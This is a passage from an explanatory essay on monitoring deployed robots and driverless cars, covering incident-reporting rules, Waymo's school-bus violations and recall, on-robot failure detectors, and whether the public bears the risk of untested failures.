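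In the small fleet, the stricter rule would take more than 20 years to detect a tripling in the rate of severe failures. The maker should instead investigate every severe failure. At the normal rate, that would mean about one investigation every five years. If the rate tripled, the first case would come after 20 months on average. One case gives almost no information about the rate, so the investigators would have to use the robot's recordings to find out what went wrong.

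### What companies have to report

The UN rules for driverless cars require makers to keep monitoring their vehicles and reporting on them after deployment, as S&P Global's *UN forum adopts global safety framework for automated driving systems* explains. Makers file short-term reports on critical occurrences and periodic reports on the vehicles' general performance, according to the documents listed by GlobalAutoRegs. Under Regulation No. 185, these reports go to the authority that approved the vehicle.

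Under the draft guidance, reportable occurrences include cars driving outside their operational domain or failing to reach a safe state when something goes wrong, as well as crashes. In October 2026, before the regulation was in force, the European Commission was already proposing amendments to the monitoring provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

The Commission has also tested indicators that makers could track between crashes. It used recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from SHRP2, an American study of ordinary drivers. If one crash and one stretch of normal driving were picked at random, the gap to the vehicle in front would correctly rank the crash as more dangerous 88.3% of the time, and the estimated time to a collision would do so 83.2% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Both indicators are useful, but nearly all driving is normal, so most of the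 stretches they flag would be harmless. The recordings also include only human drivers' crashes, so the results may not hold for automated vehicles.

In the United States, companies with driverless cars report crashes under a 2021 NHTSA order. Since a 2025 amendment, they have had five days to report serious crashes and can report minor ones monthly. In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, leaving her with minor injuries. Waymo told the agency the same day and filed the required report five days later, according to NHTSA. The order works reasonably well for crashes, but it doesn't cover cars that break traffic laws without hitting anything.

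Medical device makers have a wider duty to report. They must tell the FDA about deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that could cause either if they happened again. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries but can choose whether to report malfunctions.

| System | What triggers a report | Who reports | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Critical occurrences, some without a crash | The vehicle's maker | Short-term reports, plus periodic ones |
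| US crash-reporting order | Crashes | Companies that make or operate the cars | Within five days if serious, monthly if minor |
| FDA device reports | Deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions | Makers, and hospitals in some cases | 30 days for makers, or five working days if urgent |
| US consumer product law | Signs of a dangerous defect | Makers, importers and sellers | Within 24 hours |

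*Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues, 2016) analysed the FDA's 10,624 reports on surgical robots from 2000 to 2013. The reports included 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 malfunctions. In about 15% of the reports, burnt or broken pieces of an instrument had fallen into the patient. The combined rate of deaths and injuries stayed fairly steady at about 83 per 100,000 operations.

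That steady figure is hard to interpret. If robots became safer while hospitals became more willing to report, the two trends could cancel out. A report also doesn't establish that the robot caused the harm, since patients die in conventional surgery too. Surgeons controlled all these robots, so one who clipped the wrong duct might record it as a surgical complication and never report the device. The same mistake by a learned policy would be a device failure, but a hospital used to the old distinction might still record it as a complication.

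### Duties for household and humanoid robots

Household robots have no comparable reporting system of their own. In the United States, their makers have a general duty to report dangerous defects within 24 hours. In the EU, the General Product Safety Regulation requires makers of consumer products to report any accident that causes death or serious injury, without undue delay after learning of it. Under the Machinery Regulation, a maker that finds its machine presents a risk must also inform the national authorities. The AI Act adds incident reports for high-risk systems, but the laundry robot's folding policy probably won't count as high-risk.

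Humanoid robots in American warehouses come under workplace law, which requires employers to report a worker's death within eight hours and an amputation or hospital stay within 24. If a robot collapses a metre from someone and hurts nobody, the employer doesn't have to tell the safety authority, and the robot's maker may never hear of it.

These duties all start with an injury or a known danger. They generally don't require makers to report how many hours their robots have worked, so an authority that received ten accident reports couldn't calculate an accident rate. A regulator could require those figures at little cost, because most such robots connect to the internet and could count their own hours.

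### Waymo and the school buses

In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off, and wait until it moves again or the driver signals. The Austin school district has cameras on all 519 of its buses to catch drivers who don't. The cameras began recording Waymo's cars passing stopped buses in the first week of the school year, in August 2025, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*. District officials recognised the pattern by October, when they had 12 cases.

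On 22 September, somebody in Atlanta filmed a Waymo car driving around a stopped school bus while children were getting off. The video led NHTSA to open an investigation on 17 October. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, so the agency thought earlier incidents were likely (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

Waymo's own monitoring had also picked up an event on 22 September. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes the cause its engineers found in October. The cars had long had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed the separate part of the software that predicts what other road users will do. After that, the older feature sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the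 car drove on.

The bus cameras detected the behaviour first, but Waymo found a cause. Some of the district's cases may date from before the faulty release was widespread. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, so at least seven of the 19 violations Austin had recorded by 20 November either had another cause or hadn't been traced.

Waymo decided on a fix on 30 October and installed it between 5 and 17 November, eight weeks after the first event it identified. It told the district on 5 November that updates were in place. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter from the district's lawyers, reports five violations after that assurance. In one, a car drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. The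 five violations show that Waymo reassured the district too early, but they are weak evidence against the fix itself, because the latest happened on 14 November, before Waymo had finished installing it.

On 24 November, the head of NHTSA's defects office asked Waymo whether it had stopped driving at those times and whether it planned a recall (Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo filed one on 10 December, covering 3,067 vehicles that already had the new software. It believed its cars now handled school buses better than human drivers, and it refused to suspend service, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). A spokesperson also said its cars had 12 times fewer crashes with injured pedestrians than human benchmarks, as FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*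 reports. That figure is an average over all driving, so it provides little evidence about one unusual situation.

Comparing Waymo's cars with human drivers requires knowing how often each encountered a stopped bus. Austin had issued more than 6,700 citations since August, and Waymo received 19 of them, or about 0.3%. If Waymo's cars made up more than 0.3% of the vehicles that encountered a stopped bus, they broke the law less often per encounter than other vehicles did. In December, NHTSA asked Waymo for the number of encounters and how it had learned of each incident (*Information Request ID PE25013-1*, 2025).

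In early December, the district lent Waymo seven buses and a car park for four hours of tests, but two or three more violations followed, and the total reached 24 by mid-January (School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*). Five of those violations came in the six or so school weeks after the fix, compared with about nine expected at the earlier rate of 1.5 a week. If the rate had not changed, there would still have been about a 12% chance of seeing five or fewer.

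One of these cases appears to have had a quite different cause. On 12 January, a Waymo car stopped for a bus and asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. Five human drivers also passed the bus. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents and recommends changes, describes the incident in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) and is still investigating the cause.

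On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the school bus incidents it knew of had happened after the recall fix was complete (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). The total is confidential (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the*, 2026).

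The first fix didn't end the violations, although it may have removed the fault it was written for. Most incidents came after the fix, but that period was much longer than the one before it, so the count doesn't show that the cars got worse. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, which is encouraging, but those months include the summer holidays, and a car gets a citation only if a camera or a police officer catches it. Koopman argues in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that there are probably many more cases in places where buses have no cameras.

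### What a recall can do

Waymo owned every affected car, so it could install the remedy in all of them within two weeks and didn't have to notify any owners. The maker of a household robot would have to reach people who had moved, resold the robot or disconnected it from the internet. A mechanical fault would be even harder to fix, since owners would have to send the robot back or let a technician in.

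A recall can also begin with a restriction. In 2026, Waymo found that its cars might slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads. According to NHTSA, it had tightened its weather limits and updated its maps across the fleet by 20 April, while it was still developing the final remedy. It also restricted freeway driving to deal with closed construction zones. The Austin district had asked for a similar restriction during certain hours of the day.

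A restriction works even if the company has misunderstood the cause. Keeping the cars away from school buses would have prevented violations caused by the August release, the remote assistant's mistake or any fault that nobody has found yet.

### Detectors that run on the robot

A runtime failure detector runs alongside a learned policy and raises an alarm when the policy seems to be failing. On 12 January, Waymo's car detected that it needed help, which is what such detectors are for. They could be most useful for failures that no person notices.

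Agia's detector, Sentinel, looks for conflicting plans and for a lack of progress on the task. To compare plans, it draws many from the policy at one moment and many more shortly afterwards, then adds up how far the two sets disagree over the run. The tests included closing a box, covering an object and tucking in a real chair. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (2024), an earlier paper on Sentinel by Agia and colleagues, reports that the two checks together detected 18% more failures than either did alone.

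A maker can set the false-alarm rate without having seen a single failure. It records n successful runs and puts the threshold at the highest score among them. If the next successful run comes from the same conditions, its chance of exceeding the threshold is

1/(n + 1)

With 19 recorded runs, the false-alarm rate is 5%, so a robot that does one run a day would stop needlessly about every three weeks. With 999 recorded runs, it would stop needlessly about once every three years. These figures hold only in homes like those where the runs were recorded.

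Measuring the detection rate is harder because it requires failures to test the detector on. A detector that catches all of 20 staged failures could still be missing up to 14% of failures like them. The maker can't measure the detection rate for a kind of failure that has never occurred. A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but makes the detector miss more failures.

An alarm must also come in time and lead to the right response. Suppose the detector catches 90% of dangerous failures, 80% of those alarms come early enough, and the robot or a remote assistant responds correctly to 95% of those. The detector then prevents about 68% of the injuries. Sentinel's progress check uses a vision-language model, which can be slow, so it suits problems like a shirt that remains unfolded but would probably be too late for a gripper closing on a hand.

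The maker can also use the alarms in its monitoring, but someone has to review them. With a 5% false-alarm rate, 10,000 robots doing one run a day would produce about 500 false alarms daily.

### Whether the public becomes the test population

Critics object that a regulator who relies on monitoring learns of failures through injuries to the public. The detection arithmetic supports this objection. If the rate of severe injuries tripled, a regulator counting them would detect the change only after about eight people had been injured. In Austin, the people at risk were schoolchildren, who had no say in whether to accept the risk and mostly did not benefit from the taxis.

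The common argument that no earlier evidence can replace use by the public holds for rare failures and for settings that nobody has anticipated. A trial before sale that was long enough to reveal rare failures would itself have to take place in ordinary homes.

But that reply doesn't excuse a failure that a company could have found before release. Every driver knows to stop for a stopped school bus, so the company could have tested for this one. If the August release drove past stopped buses in at least 1% of encounters, 299 varied encounters on a test track would have had at least a 95% chance of revealing the failure. If the failure was much rarer, those tests would probably have missed it. Outsiders can't tell which was the case without the number of encounters, which is a good reason to make companies publish it.

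The reply also doesn't justify continuing unchanged once monitoring has found a problem. By 20 November, Waymo knew that its cars had repeatedly passed stopped buses, and it had only a few days' evidence that the fix worked. Keeping the cars off the road during school hours would have lost Waymo some revenue and inconvenienced some passengers. That seems reasonable while a company checks its fix, particularly when the people at risk are children who aren't its customers.

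Before a robot goes on sale, regulators could require the maker to state how many injuries would occur before its alarm rule detected a given increase in the injury rate. If the answer is eight severe injuries, the regulator can require an investigation after the first one and require the maker to restrict the robot until the investigation ends.
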